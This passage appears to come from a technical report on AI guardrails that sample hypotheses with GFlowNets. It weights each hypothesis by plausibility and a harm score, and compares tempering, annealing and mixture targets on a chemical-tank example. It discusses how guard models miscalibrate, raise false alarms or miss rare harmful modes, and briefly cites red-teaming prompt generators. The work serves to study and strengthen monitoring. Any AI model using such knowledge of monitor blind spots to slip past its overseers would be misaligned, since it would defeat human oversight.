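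Turning a written specification into a probability is still an open problem, and Bengio considers it impractical to have people label enough examples by hand. There is also a theoretical limit, since *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For policies without such an algorithm, a program that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not show how often errors happen in practice.

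### A probability, a threshold or a severity

A pass/fail score is 1 if the probability of harm reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A graded score also accounts for how bad the harm would be. Suppose an accident would injure one person under A, B or C, ten under D and a hundred under E, and the graded score is the expected number of injuries. The table gives each hypothesis's share of the tilted draws under the three scores.

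| Hypothesis | Probability of harm | Pass/fail at 0.5 | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| B | 5.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| C | 58.8% | 75% | 6.1% |
| D | 23.5% | 20% | 24.5% |
| E | 6.5% | 5% | 68.2% |

The pass/fail score removes A and B and divides the draws among C, D and E by plausibility alone. D gets slightly less than before, although it is more dangerous than C. The total Z is now the posterior probability that the action is dangerous (0.02) rather than the average harm (0.0153). This score suits a guardrail that blocks an action whenever a sufficiently plausible hypothesis exceeds the same threshold, because every draw is then a possible reason to block. However, small changes in the threshold can have large effects. At 0.7, C's share drops from 75 percent to zero.

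Weighting by the expected number of injuries directs the search towards rare but very large accidents. This weighting needs a scale with meaningful ratios, which many published harm scales lack. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates medical advice from 0 to 5, with "stop your insulin" at 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse at 1. These ratings only rank advice by harm, so the paper takes the highest rating across categories rather than their sum. Multiplying a posterior by such a rating would treat the insulin advice as five times as bad as the rinse. In the tank example, replacing 1, 10 and 100 injuries with the grades 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order but cuts E's share from 68 to 14 percent.

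Some scales also mix severity with likelihood. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels. A response can reach the top level either because the harm would be severe or because a moderate harm is very likely. Multiplying this grade by the probability of harm would therefore count likelihood twice.

### Scores that are zero almost everywhere

The trajectory balance loss contains the logarithm of the reward, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so with a pass/fail score, a single draw of hypothesis A would break training. Graded scores can have the same problem. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific answers, computes its score by multiplying several factors, one of which is 0 if the model refuses, so a refusal scores zero however hazardous the question was. The usual fix is to set a minimum above zero. The 2026 safety case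 clips probabilities to stay slightly above 0 and below 1 before computing log-odds, and a harm score can use a similar limit or an added constant.

A floor makes the loss finite, but it does not help the sampler find harm. Suppose three hypotheses put the start of decomposition at 95, 110 and 130 °C. Heating to 90 °C is safe under all three, so they get the same floor score, and a sampler that has drawn only these temperatures gets no signal favoring lower ones. *Generative Augmented Flow Networks* (2022) tested GFlowNets on square grids, 64 or 128 cells wide, with a reward of 1 at three goals near the corners and 0 everywhere else. Training could get stuck on some of the goals and miss the rest.

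Engineers who estimate how often autonomous systems fail have had the same problem. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that a pass/fail target gives gradient-based samplers no information about how to move a safe trajectory closer to failure, and replaces the sharp boundary with a narrow bell curve over the distance to failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses an S-shaped logistic curve instead. With a logistic curve five degrees wide, the three hypotheses would score about 0.27, 0.018 and 0.0003, so the sampler would learn to propose lower temperatures more often. However, some of the draws would then go to harmless near misses. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) reduces this problem by starting with a gentle curve and sharpening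 it during training.

The probability of harm is often already a smooth score, and taking its logarithm makes even tiny values useful. A rise from one in a hundred million to one in a million changes the log reward as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1. This works only if the program computes the probability accurately. If it simulates the action a thousand times and counts accidents, it will nearly always estimate both of the tiny probabilities as zero. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in engineering design, where all the simulated conditions may lie far from failure and leave almost no gradient to follow. The paper's method draws conditions from a distribution three times as wide and corrects for the difference, which worked well for failure probabilities between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

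Goliński and colleagues could keep a pass/fail function in their tail-probability test because they knew where the tail began and drew their training examples from beyond the cutoff. A guardrail's designers usually don't know where the dangerous hypotheses are.

### A different target for every action

The posterior is the same whatever the agent proposes, but the harm score depends on the action and its context. Tilting for the wrong action can therefore be worse than not tilting. Suppose the agent proposes to flush the tank with cold water, which has a harm score of 0.5 under B and 0.001 under the other hypotheses. B's share of the tilted target is then 98 percent, but a sampler trained for the heating would draw B only 5.2 percent of the time, less than its 8 percent share of the plain posterior.

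Training a new sampler for every action would be too slow. *GFlowNet Foundations* defines a conditional GFlowNet, which takes the query as an extra input, so one network can learn many targets and apply what it learns from one query to another. The trajectory balance loss uses the total Z, which is different for each query, so a second network or output has to learn Z as a function of the query. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) proposes using such learned totals to estimate intractable averages in one pass. Here, they would estimate the average harm of each action.

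But the learned total tends to be too low. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a sampler trains on its own draws, the best-fitting log Z is lower than the true value by the KL divergence between the sampler and its target. The proof is for a counting problem, but the algebra is the same for any positive reward. If a sampler for the heating drew A, B and C in the right proportions and never drew D or E, its learned Z would be 0.0107 instead of 0.0153. When the posterior is known, the error always makes the action look safer. If a second network has to learn the posterior's total, that total is also too low, and the ratio of the two can be too high or too low.

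Chen and colleagues avoid learning Z by using a log-variance loss. For several draws from the same query, the loss computes the log reward minus the log-probability of the trajectory, and penalises the variance of the results. At the optimum, these results all equal log Z, so the network never needs Z as an input. They estimate Z by importance sampling instead. This estimate is correct on average if the sampler can draw every object, but it will usually be too low if the sampler rarely draws an important mode.

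Their results show how well one conditional sampler can generalise. The task was to draw tables of zeros and ones with given row and column sums. After training on 1,904 sets of sums, the network matched or beat the best of 31 hand-designed methods on 1,187 of 1,190 new sets. Its weighted draws had a median efficiency of 99.8 percent, where 100 percent means that every draw counts equally. This is encouraging, but the task is easier than a guardrail's. Every valid table has the same reward, so there is no rare mode to find. Completing a partly filled table is also a smaller problem of the same type, while two actions at a chemical plant may have little in common.

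The sampler's accuracy also depends on the choice of training queries. Goliński and colleagues conditioned their sampler on the position of the cutoff and trained it on positions drawn evenly from a range. They warn that a network will not learn every query perfectly, so the choice of range affects which queries it learns well. Their loss also weights each query by its average, so an action with an average harm of 0.5 would count 33 times as much as the heating. This favours obviously dangerous actions over borderline ones, where the guardrail most needs to be accurate.

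*Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Generative Flow Networks* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, training a network once to reach any specified outcome and then adapting it to a new reward. Adapting the network still takes training steps, so the approach is better suited to a new class of actions than to a decision due in seconds.

To save computation, a single target can cover a whole set of actions, with each hypothesis scored by the worst action in the set. For heating and flushing together, B gets 73 percent of the draws and D gets 6.6 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding D takes 44 draws, compared with 12 under the heating's own target and 748 under the posterior. The guardrail can store these draws and reuse them for both actions. The total, 0.0545, is an upper limit on the average harm of each action, so a guardrail with a threshold above that could allow both at once.

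As the set of actions grows, this target favors harmful hypotheses less. With enough actions, almost every hypothesis makes at least one of them disastrous, so all the scores approach 1 and the target reverts to the plain posterior. It can also miss hypotheses that are dangerous only for an action outside the set. A conditional sampler keeps the targets separate, but it takes more compute to train and may fail without warning on unfamiliar queries.

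### Several kinds of harm

Suppose the specified harm is any injury, and that hypotheses A, B and C predict only burst pipes, D predicts only explosions, and E predicts only gas leaks. If one probability score covers all injuries, the burst-pipe hypotheses make up 70 percent of the tilted draws and the gas-leak hypothesis makes up 6.5 percent. A perfect sampler would produce the same shares, because the evidence makes burst pipes more plausible.

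Conditioning the sampler on the kind of harm changes this. The harm score becomes the probability of that kind, and the guardrail sets how many draws each kind gets. If it divides them equally, gas leaks get a third, and the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of finding E falls from 45 to 8. The sampler has three totals, 0.0107, 0.0036 and 0.001, which add up to the average harm because only one of the three accidents can happen at a time here. If one accident could involve two kinds of harm, the sum would count it twice. The designers also have to list the kinds beforehand, so they need a category for other injuries.

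Training can narrow the range of harms further than the target does. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) studied GFlowNets that generate prompts to provoke harmful answers from language models, using one score for all harms. The prompts collapsed into a single category of hazard, even though they appeared varied on a standard measure of difference in meaning. *Active Attacks* therefore proposes measuring diversity by category, which would be a sensible check on a hypothesis sampler too.

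*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) scores answers on seven dimensions and flags an answer if its highest score reaches 0.4. It uses a weighted sum only for ranking. With equal weights, an answer that scored 0.9 on one dimension and zero on the others would have a sum of 0.13, so the maximum is the safer rule for a verdict. Taking the maximum does not make a sampler's draws more varied, however. In the tank example, each hypothesis predicts only one kind of injury, so the maximum equals the sum and burst pipes still make up 70 percent of the draws.

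### Errors in the score

If the program scores D at 0.09 instead of 0.9, D's share of the draws falls from 23.5 to 3.0 percent, and finding it takes 99 draws instead of 12. If the guardrail uses the same faulty score to evaluate its draws, D will also look a tenth as dangerous when it is drawn. A slower, more careful scorer could correct that second error, but it can only examine the hypotheses that the sampler draws.

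Overestimates matter most for plausible hypotheses. If A's score is too high by 0.015, A takes half of the draws and D's share falls to 12.5 percent. The same error in D's score would hardly change anything. The usual accuracy measures don't distinguish between these errors. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.3 percent for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5 percent after a simple rescaling. A gap of 1.5 percent is good for a classifier, but it is 15 times A's correct score of 0.001. The paper also reports that a guard that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. As a harm score, its output would be close to pass/fail, with the same missing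 gradient.

False alarms can be common. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on the plans of AI agents that act in physical environments. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had a false alarm rate of 18.4 percent, and another guardrail, EMBGuard, had a rate of 26.8 percent. Adding the agent's camera image cut EMBGuard's rate to 18.1 percent, but the paper attributes this to a weaker safety signal that also lets attacks through. If a scorer raised a false alarm on A and gave it a score of 0.5, A would take 97 percent of the tilted draws and D less than 1 percent. These guardrails judge responses and plans, so the error rates for explanations of data could be higher or lower.

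A language model asked directly for the probability of harm may also give inconsistent answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that such models break simple rules of probability, such as the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. A sampler that favors high scores may also find hypotheses that score high because of the scorer's flaws.

One response is to accept an imperfect score and adjust the decision threshold. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. Using cases with known outcomes, it picks the highest threshold that keeps the rate of harmful actions within a budget. With 999 cases and a budget of 1 percent, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. The guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a temperature nobody has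 tried. A budget of one in a million would require at least 999,999 cases. Adjusting the threshold also doesn't change the sampler's target, so a D scored ten times too low would still get 3.0 percent of the draws.

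## Tempering the posterior and the harm score

The plain product p × h sets an exchange rate between plausibility and harm: a hypothesis with a tenth of another's posterior needs ten times the harm score to get the same share of the draws. Designers can change this rate by tempering, which means raising the posterior, the harm score or their product to a power. The general target is proportional to

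p(θ)^α × h(θ)^β

The target p^α × h^β is the plain posterior when α = 1 and β = 0, and the harm-tilted target when both exponents are 1. (This α is unrelated to the α that decides which hypotheses the set-based guardrail admits.) An exponent below 1 flattens the differences between hypotheses, and an exponent above 1 sharpens them. A third exponent, γ, applies to the whole product, giving (p × h)^γ. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where high temperatures go with flat distributions, so a "low temperature" in this literature means a large exponent.

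Raising p^α h^β to the power γ multiplies both exponents by γ. For example, α = 0.5 with β = 1 gives the same target as α = 1 with β = 2 and γ = 0.5. The designer therefore has only two independent choices, the ratio of β to α, which determines how the hypotheses rank, and the overall size of the exponents, which determines how strongly the draws concentrate on the top of the ranking.

The table shows four settings for the five hypotheses about the second tank. Any exponent not named is 1. The last two columns give the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of finding D and E, respectively. Without tempering, these numbers are 12 and 45.

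| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | Draws for D | Draws for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 53.8% | 15.1% | 22.0% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 41 | 157 |
| β = 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 56.0% | 33.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 28 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 44.3% | 34.3% | 19.1% | 8 | 15 |
| γ = 2 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 84.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% | 21 | 288 |

### When harm outranks plausibility

A harmful hypothesis gets more draws than a benign one if its value of p^α h^β is larger. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the crossover rule:

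α × (log p of benign − log p of harmful) < β × (log h of harmful − log h of benign)

The first bracket is the harmful hypothesis's log-posterior deficit, and the second is the log ratio of the harm scores. With natural logarithms, both are in nats. C has a deficit of 4.1 nats relative to A, but its harm score is 600 times as high, a log ratio of 6.4 nats. C therefore outranks A whenever β/α is above 0.64. In the first row, β = 0.5 is too low for this, so A still gets more than half the draws.

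A thousandfold harm ratio is a log difference of 6.9 nats, which can't offset a log-posterior deficit of 30 nats at α = β = 1. Offsetting it requires 6.9β > 30α, so β must be more than 4.3 times α. Changing γ doesn't help, because γ multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels.

*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) makes the same point about drug design, where a molecule may have to bind several shapes of one protein. In its example, one molecule scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on three shapes, and another scores about 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher weighted average, so it ranks higher at every temperature. The second ranks higher only if the designer changes the score itself, for example by averaging just each molecule's worst results.

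The rule matters more as data accumulate, because deficits can grow without limit while the log ratio of the harm scores stays fixed. Suppose the benign hypothesis is true and each observation favours it by 0.01 nats on average. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, a thousandfold harm ratio no longer offsets the harmful one's deficit after about 690 observations, and the deficit reaches 30 nats after 3,000. The effect of a tilt with fixed exponents therefore fades, and the target moves back towards the posterior. Tilting keeps its full effect only between hypotheses that predict the same data, like those about the first tank.

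Fading is usually the right behaviour if the model of the data is sound, because a true hypothesis is unlikely to develop a large deficit. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on how far the true hypothesis's posterior is likely to fall, which also limits its deficit. If a catastrophic hypothesis is true and had a prior of 0.02, there is at least a 90 percent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.1 × 0.02, which keeps its deficit within log(1/0.002), or 6.2 nats. At α = β = 1, a thousandfold harm ratio is enough to offset that deficit. For a prior of one in a million, the limit is 16.1 nats, and the same harm ratio offsets it only if β/α is above 2.3. A true hypothesis with a prior of 0.02 has at most about a one in 200 billion chance of ever reaching a deficit of 30 nats.

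The best reason to override such a deficit is doubt about the model that produced it. Suppose the plant logs the tank's temperature every minute, and ten successive readings carry about as much information as one. A program that treats 3,000 readings as independent will calculate a deficit of 30 nats when the evidence supports only 3. Setting α to 0.1 corrects this but also flattens the prior, which needed no correction. A designer can avoid that by tempering only the likelihood. *DynGFN* (2023), a GFlowNet that samples hypotheses about how genes regulate one another, has a temperature of this kind, which scales the weight of prediction errors in the reward. Its designers chose the value by testing which settings performed well. A guardrail's designers would find that harder, since they have few accidents to test against.

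### Flattening the posterior

Setting α to 0.5 spreads the draws more evenly over the catastrophic modes. C, D and E get 44, 34 and 19 percent, and finding E takes 15 draws instead of 45.

Flattening the posterior also admits hypotheses that deserve no attention. Suppose the space also contains a million far-fetched hypotheses, each with a posterior of one in a trillion and a harm score of 1. Under the untempered product, they make up less than 0.01 percent of the draws together. With α = 0.5, each one's posterior counts as one in a million, and together they make up 86 percent. A guardrail could discard draws below some minimum posterior, but only about one draw in seven would remain. There are many more ways to explain data badly than well, so a real hypothesis space is likely to contain far more than a million far-fetched hypotheses.

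Flattening also makes the target depend on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Splitting C into ten equal variants, as in the earlier example, leaves their combined share unchanged only when α and γ are 1. With α = 0.5, that share rises from 44 to 72 percent, and D's share falls from 34 to 18. With γ = 2, the variants' combined share instead falls from 84 to 34 percent.

In continuous spaces, the same effect favours wide modes over narrow ones. *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (2025) gives an example of two bell-shaped modes with equal weight but different widths, where tempering distorts the weights by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions and α = 0.5, a mode half as wide as the other ends up with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. A catastrophic hypothesis could well form a narrow mode if it predicts disaster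 only when many quantities take particular values. Flattening the posterior to find more catastrophic modes would then make this one harder to find. Raising β avoids the problem as long as the harm score is roughly constant across the mode.

### Sharpening the score or the product

A larger β shifts draws from benign hypotheses to harmful ones, and from moderately harmful ones to the most harmful. At β = 2, A and B are almost never drawn, and D and E have become more likely relative to C. D becomes more likely than C once β exceeds 3.3. This shift suits a guardrail that searches for the highest harm score among sufficiently plausible hypotheses.

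An exponent of β = 2 does not suit a guardrail that estimates average harm from a single sampler. About 91 percent of the time, 100 draws contain neither A nor B, and the self-normalised estimate is then around 0.68 instead of 0.0153. A smaller exponent is better for this purpose. With β = 0.5, the typical error over 100 draws is about 0.0030, close to the minimum of 0.0027 for any self-normalised method, while β = 1 gives about 0.0055. The best exponent in another problem will depend on its posteriors and harm scores.

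Raising γ concentrates the draws on the hypothesis with the largest product. In the earlier example of one hypothesis with a product of 0.009 and a thousand with 0.00009 each, the first hypothesis gets 9 percent of the draws at γ = 1 and 91 percent at γ = 2. This is the low-temperature sampling that Bengio and colleagues suggested for finding the maximum. It also makes the sampler draw the other modes less often. In the five-hypothesis example, γ = 2 raises the wait for E from 45 draws to 288, and at γ = 5 the sampler draws C 99 percent of the time.

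Searching for a single maximum is risky when the score is unreliable, because the maximum may be a scoring error. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar risk in dividing a program's operations among four processors. The researchers used a quick, approximate estimate of running time to pick candidate schedules, then tested them on more realistic models of the hardware. A reinforcement learning method that seeks the highest reward did slightly better on the estimate, with a speedup of 3.28 over a single processor, compared with 3.21 for the GFlowNet. When the realistic model limited the rate of data transfer between processors, the average speedup was 1.38 for the reinforcement learning method and 1.78 for the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's candidates were more varied, so fewer of them depended on errors in the estimate. Its target distribution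 was itself quite sharp, so the experiment is evidence against settling for one or a few similar solutions, not against large exponents in general.

### Why sharp targets are hard to fit

In the trajectory balance loss, γ multiplies the log reward. C's product is ten times A's, so their logs differ by 2.3 nats. With γ = 10 the difference becomes 23 nats, and the network has to reproduce it through the probabilities of its individual steps. γ also multiplies small errors in the network's relative log-rewards.

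In *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*, Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to design molecules and letter sequences, raising the whole reward to exponents of 16, 32, 48 and 96. Larger exponents made the samples less varied but brought them closer to the reward's peaks. Very large exponents made training harder and the results worse, and the best value depended on the task. Similarly, *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that, on a difficult task of designing RNA-binding sequences, an exponent of 20 gave a higher average reward than 10 but was unstable, and 10 was better overall. The paper attributes the loss of variety to large exponents turning middling rewards into low ones.

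These exponents are larger than a guardrail would need, because the rewards in such tasks often differ by only a few percent. An exponent of 32 turns scores of 0.9 and 0.8 into rewards that differ by a factor of 43. Untempered posteriors and harm scores can differ by far more than that, so even a target with α = β = 1 may be hard to fit.

Some of the problems are numerical. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) considers a reward between 0 and 1 divided by a temperature of 0.005, which can produce unnormalised probabilities as large as e²⁰⁰, too large for many number formats. The paper flattens the target and the network's distribution by raising them to the same power before comparing them. If the flattened distributions match, so do the originals. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner instead keep the log reward at or above −25 during training. In a guardrail, a limit like this would erase the difference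 between a deficit of 30 nats and one of 300. That matters little if few hypotheses fall below the limit, but a very large number of them could take a noticeable share of the draws.

### Raising β gradually

Engineers can train the sampler on a sharp target in stages, a procedure known as annealing. If they hold α at 1 and raise β from 0 to 1, the target moves from the plain posterior to the harm-tilted one. At each stage, the program can reweight the sampler's draws to fit the next target and train the sampler on them.

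Small steps keep the reweighting efficient. In the five-hypothesis example, reweighting 1,000 posterior draws to the harm-tilted target gives the equivalent of only 24 draws from that target, because most of the posterior draws are copies of A with almost no weight. Reweighting the same draws to the target with β = 0.5 gives the equivalent of 183, and reweighting 1,000 draws from that target to the final one gives the equivalent of 385. *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (2026) trains a network in steps like these. Each of its targets is an easily sampled starting distribution times a factor raised to a power between 0 and 1. The β path has this form, with the posterior as the starting distribution. The method alternates between correcting the network's samples and refitting the network to them. It requires that each target overlap enough with the next and that the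 starting distribution cover the final target.

Annealing can work well on hypotheses. *PhyloGFN* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) trained GFlowNets to sample evolutionary trees, each a hypothesis about how a set of organisms is related. One version favours trees that need few genetic changes to explain the data. The researchers could not tell in advance which temperature would work, so they started high and lowered it periodically. On all eight real datasets, the network found the same best trees as a leading specialised program.

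The β path has a weakness, though, because a harmful mode can be negligible at its start. Suppose hypothesis G is almost certainly true and gives the action a one in a hundred million chance of causing harm. Hypothesis F has a posterior probability of one in a million and makes the harm certain. F's share of the target is 0.0001 percent at β = 0, 0.01 percent at β = 0.25, 1 percent at β = 0.5, 50 percent at β = 0.75 and 99 percent at β = 1. A sampler that could follow the target would find F easily by β = 0.5, but the network can't learn F until the program has drawn it. If the network learns the posterior perfectly at the start and the program takes 10,000 draws at each of five stages, the program has about a 5 percent chance of drawing F.

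Other samplers have the same difficulty. *Annealed Leap-Point Sampler for Multimodal Target Distributions* (2021) notes that a mode with much of the probability at one temperature can have almost none at another. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) describes probability as "teleporting" between distant modes as the temperature changes, instead of moving smoothly through the space. Some methods avoid this by keeping each mode's weight constant along the path, but the paper points out that they need to know where every mode is and how wide it is. *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) takes this approach, starting from a mixture built with information about the modes. For a guardrail, that would mean giving F its final share from the beginning, which requires already knowing about F.

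Weighting the samples afterwards doesn't make up for missed modes either. *Annealed Importance Sampling* warns that annealing may not find each mode with the right probability, so it weights the result of each run to make estimates converge on the correct value as the number of runs grows. But a mode that no run has found still contributes nothing to the estimate.

The alternative is to start from a flat distribution and raise α and β together, which amounts to raising γ from 0 to 1. Changing γ never changes the order, so F outranks G throughout. *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) similarly trains on molecules first at 1,200 kelvin, where the distribution is flatter, and then moves to lower temperatures. In *Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers*, Erives, Jing and colleagues (2025) add higher temperatures to an existing annealing path because isolated modes along the path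 had limited exploration, and they report better samplers.

Starting from a flat distribution can make F hard to find in a large space. When γ is near 0, every hypothesis is about equally likely, so if the hypotheses are the 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs over ten variables, F has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸. The sampler then depends on intermediate hypotheses to lead it towards F as γ rises. *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics* (2024) gives an example in which a tempered sampler's running time grows exponentially with the distance between modes, and another in which tempering is exponentially slower than sampling a simple target directly. These proofs concern a method that moves in small random steps, so a trained network could do better or worse.

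### One network for every exponent

A temperature-conditional GFlowNet is a conditional GFlowNet that takes the exponent β as its extra input. A guardrail could use one with a small β to estimate an average and with a large β to look for the worst plausible case, without retraining. The log reward is log p + β log h, where p is the posterior and h is the harm score. Once the program has computed p and h for a hypothesis, including a catastrophic one found at a single β, it can use them to train the network at every β.

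Zhang and colleagues built an early network of this kind for their scheduling problem. They proved that if a sequence of rewards converges to a limit, any solution for the limit can be approached by a sequence of solutions for those rewards. This suggests that a network can learn how the solution changes with temperature. The solution changes fastest near zero temperature, so they gave the network the logarithm of the temperature and sampled training temperatures evenly on a logarithmic scale. The trained network also worked at a temperature of 0.005, outside its training range, and varying the temperature in training sometimes gave better results than any fixed temperature. Zhou and colleagues trained a conditional version of their tree sampler at temperatures between 1 and 4. It also approximated the target at 8, an easier extrapolation because that target is flatter than any in training.

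Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, found that simply giving the network the exponent as an extra input made training unstable. A GFlowNet produces a number, called a logit, for each possible next step and converts these logits into probabilities. Their design, Logit-GFN, uses a small second network to turn the exponent into a scaling factor, then divides all the logits by it. A smaller factor concentrates probability on the steps with the highest logits, so changing the exponent can directly sharpen the distribution.

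On a three-dimensional grid with 32 positions in each direction, they trained it with exponents between 1 and 3 and tested it with exponents up to 5. For comparison, they trained a separate network for each exponent. The table gives the average error in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Exponent γ | Separate networks | Exponent as input | Logit scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.93 | 3.61 |
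| 2 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.78 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 5.36 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 5.36 | 5.51 | 2.58 | 1.96 |

If these are averages over the grid's 32,768 cells, the largest possible error is about 6.1, so the separate networks failed almost completely at γ = 3 and above. The conditional networks learned from the flatter targets, and the design that combined both methods extrapolated best.

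Logit scaling alone is less accurate within the training range because sharpening each step differs from sharpening the whole target. Suppose the first step chooses between a branch that holds the single hypothesis with a product of 0.009 and a branch that holds the thousand hypotheses with 0.00009 each. The second branch should get 91 percent of the draws at γ = 1, but the first branch should get 91 percent at γ = 2. Halving the scaling factor instead sharpens the probabilities from γ = 1, which gives the second branch 99 percent. The network also needs the exponent as an input so that it can favor the first branch at γ = 2.

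In another test, Kim and colleagues trained Logit-GFN on exponents between 10 and 50 and measured its loss at 5,000. The loss stayed low and stable, while that of a separate network trained at 5,000 was extremely unstable. This is good evidence of numerical stability but weaker evidence of coverage, because they computed the loss on the network's own draws, which may miss a mode.

In a more direct test of coverage, Logit-GFN found more modes than ordinary GFlowNets on four molecule and genetic sequence design tasks by drawing candidates at several exponents and training on all of them. In one of the molecule tasks, gradually raising the exponents worked better than choosing them evenly, while lowering them gave quick early progress but later fell behind. However, these exponents all apply to a single reward, so they change how sharp its peaks are but not their ranking. A network conditioned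 on β has to learn a family of distributions in which the ranking changes too.

Jain and colleagues came closer to that case. One of their networks takes a set of weights as input, raises each of several rewards to its own weight, and multiplies the results. With the posterior and harm score as the two rewards, this would be p^α h^β. In two tasks, the product did worse than a weighted sum of the rewards, and they suspect that the product is less smooth and so harder to learn. A guardrail can't just switch to a sum, since a sum would give a high reward to any hypothesis with a harm score of 1, however implausible. However, the network did almost as well when training concentrated on extreme or on balanced weights as when it covered all weights evenly, so it could apparently interpolate.

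Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner measured how much accuracy is lost to this flexibility, using spaces small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their network takes an exponent between 0.5 and 8 as one of several inputs. Its error on unfamiliar settings was between 0.37 and 2.7 times the error that a perfect sampler would show from a limited number of draws. But networks trained for a single setting were 1.4 to 3.4 times as accurate for the same computation, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found at high exponents. The results probably differ because Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner drew half of their training examples at random from the whole space, so even a network with a very sharp target was trained on every region. If so, the main advantage of training across temperatures is that it helps a network find modes, and a guardrail with another way of finding them might do better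 with fixed exponents.

Other samplers have also begun to take temperature as an input. *ATLAS* (2026), a neural sampler for glass-like materials, accepts either temperature or chemical composition and can run at values not used in training. So far each model varies only one of the two. A guardrail's sampler would need to take at least the action and β as inputs together, and the action is probably harder to generalise over. *Routing by Reaching* (2026) instead trains a separate GFlowNet for each reward and combines them afterwards. With this approach, a guardrail could keep one posterior sampler for all actions. But most draws from a sampler trained on the harm score alone would be hypotheses that the data have already ruled out.

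## Mixing the tilted target with the plain posterior

Whenever β is above zero, the target p^α × h^β gives no draws to a hypothesis with a harm score of zero. If that score is a mistake, the guardrail has no chance to find out. Designers can avoid this by averaging the two distributions instead of multiplying powers of plausibility and harm. The mixture target is

m(θ) = λ p(θ) + (1 − λ) q(θ)

where p is the posterior, q is the harm-tilted target and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the posterior's weight. To draw from m, a program picks p with probability λ and q otherwise, then draws a hypothesis from the one it picked. The table shows the result for the five hypotheses about the second tank, with the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of finding D and E.

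| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Draws for D | Draws for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tilted only) | 5.9% | 5.2% | 58.8% | 23.5% | 6.5% | 12 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 5.5% | 53.1% | 21.2% | 5.9% | 13 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 47.9% | 6.6% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 3.3% | 24 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 81.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 109 | 402 |
| 1 (posterior only) | 90.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 748 | 2,995 |

In the mixture, every mode has at least λ times its posterior share and at least 1 − λ times its tilted share. An even mixture therefore needs at most about twice as many draws to find a rare hypothesis as the better of the two targets. The tempered target with β = 0.5 gives A a similar share to the mixture, but it takes over 70 percent more draws to find D or E, partly because 15 percent of its draws go to the mildly harmful B. Splitting a hypothesis into variants leaves its total share of the mixture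 unchanged but changes its total share of most tempered targets.

If the scorer wrongly gives D a harm score of zero, the even mixture still gives D 0.2 percent of the draws, so finding it takes about 1,500 draws, twice as many as under the plain posterior. Drawing D helps only if a more careful scorer re-examines the draws. The mixture does not similarly protect against false alarms. When the scorer wrongly gives A a score of 0.5, as in the earlier example, mixing lowers D's share from 0.8 to 0.6 percent.

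### Defensive mixtures

These mixtures come from importance sampling, where the risk is a proposal that almost never draws something important. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended including the original distribution as one component of the proposal. He called the mixture "defensive" because it limits the correction weights. The weight of a draw is p/m, and since m is at least λp, the weight is at most 1/λ. In the example, a draw of A has a weight of 15.3 under the tilted target and 1.9 under the even mixture.

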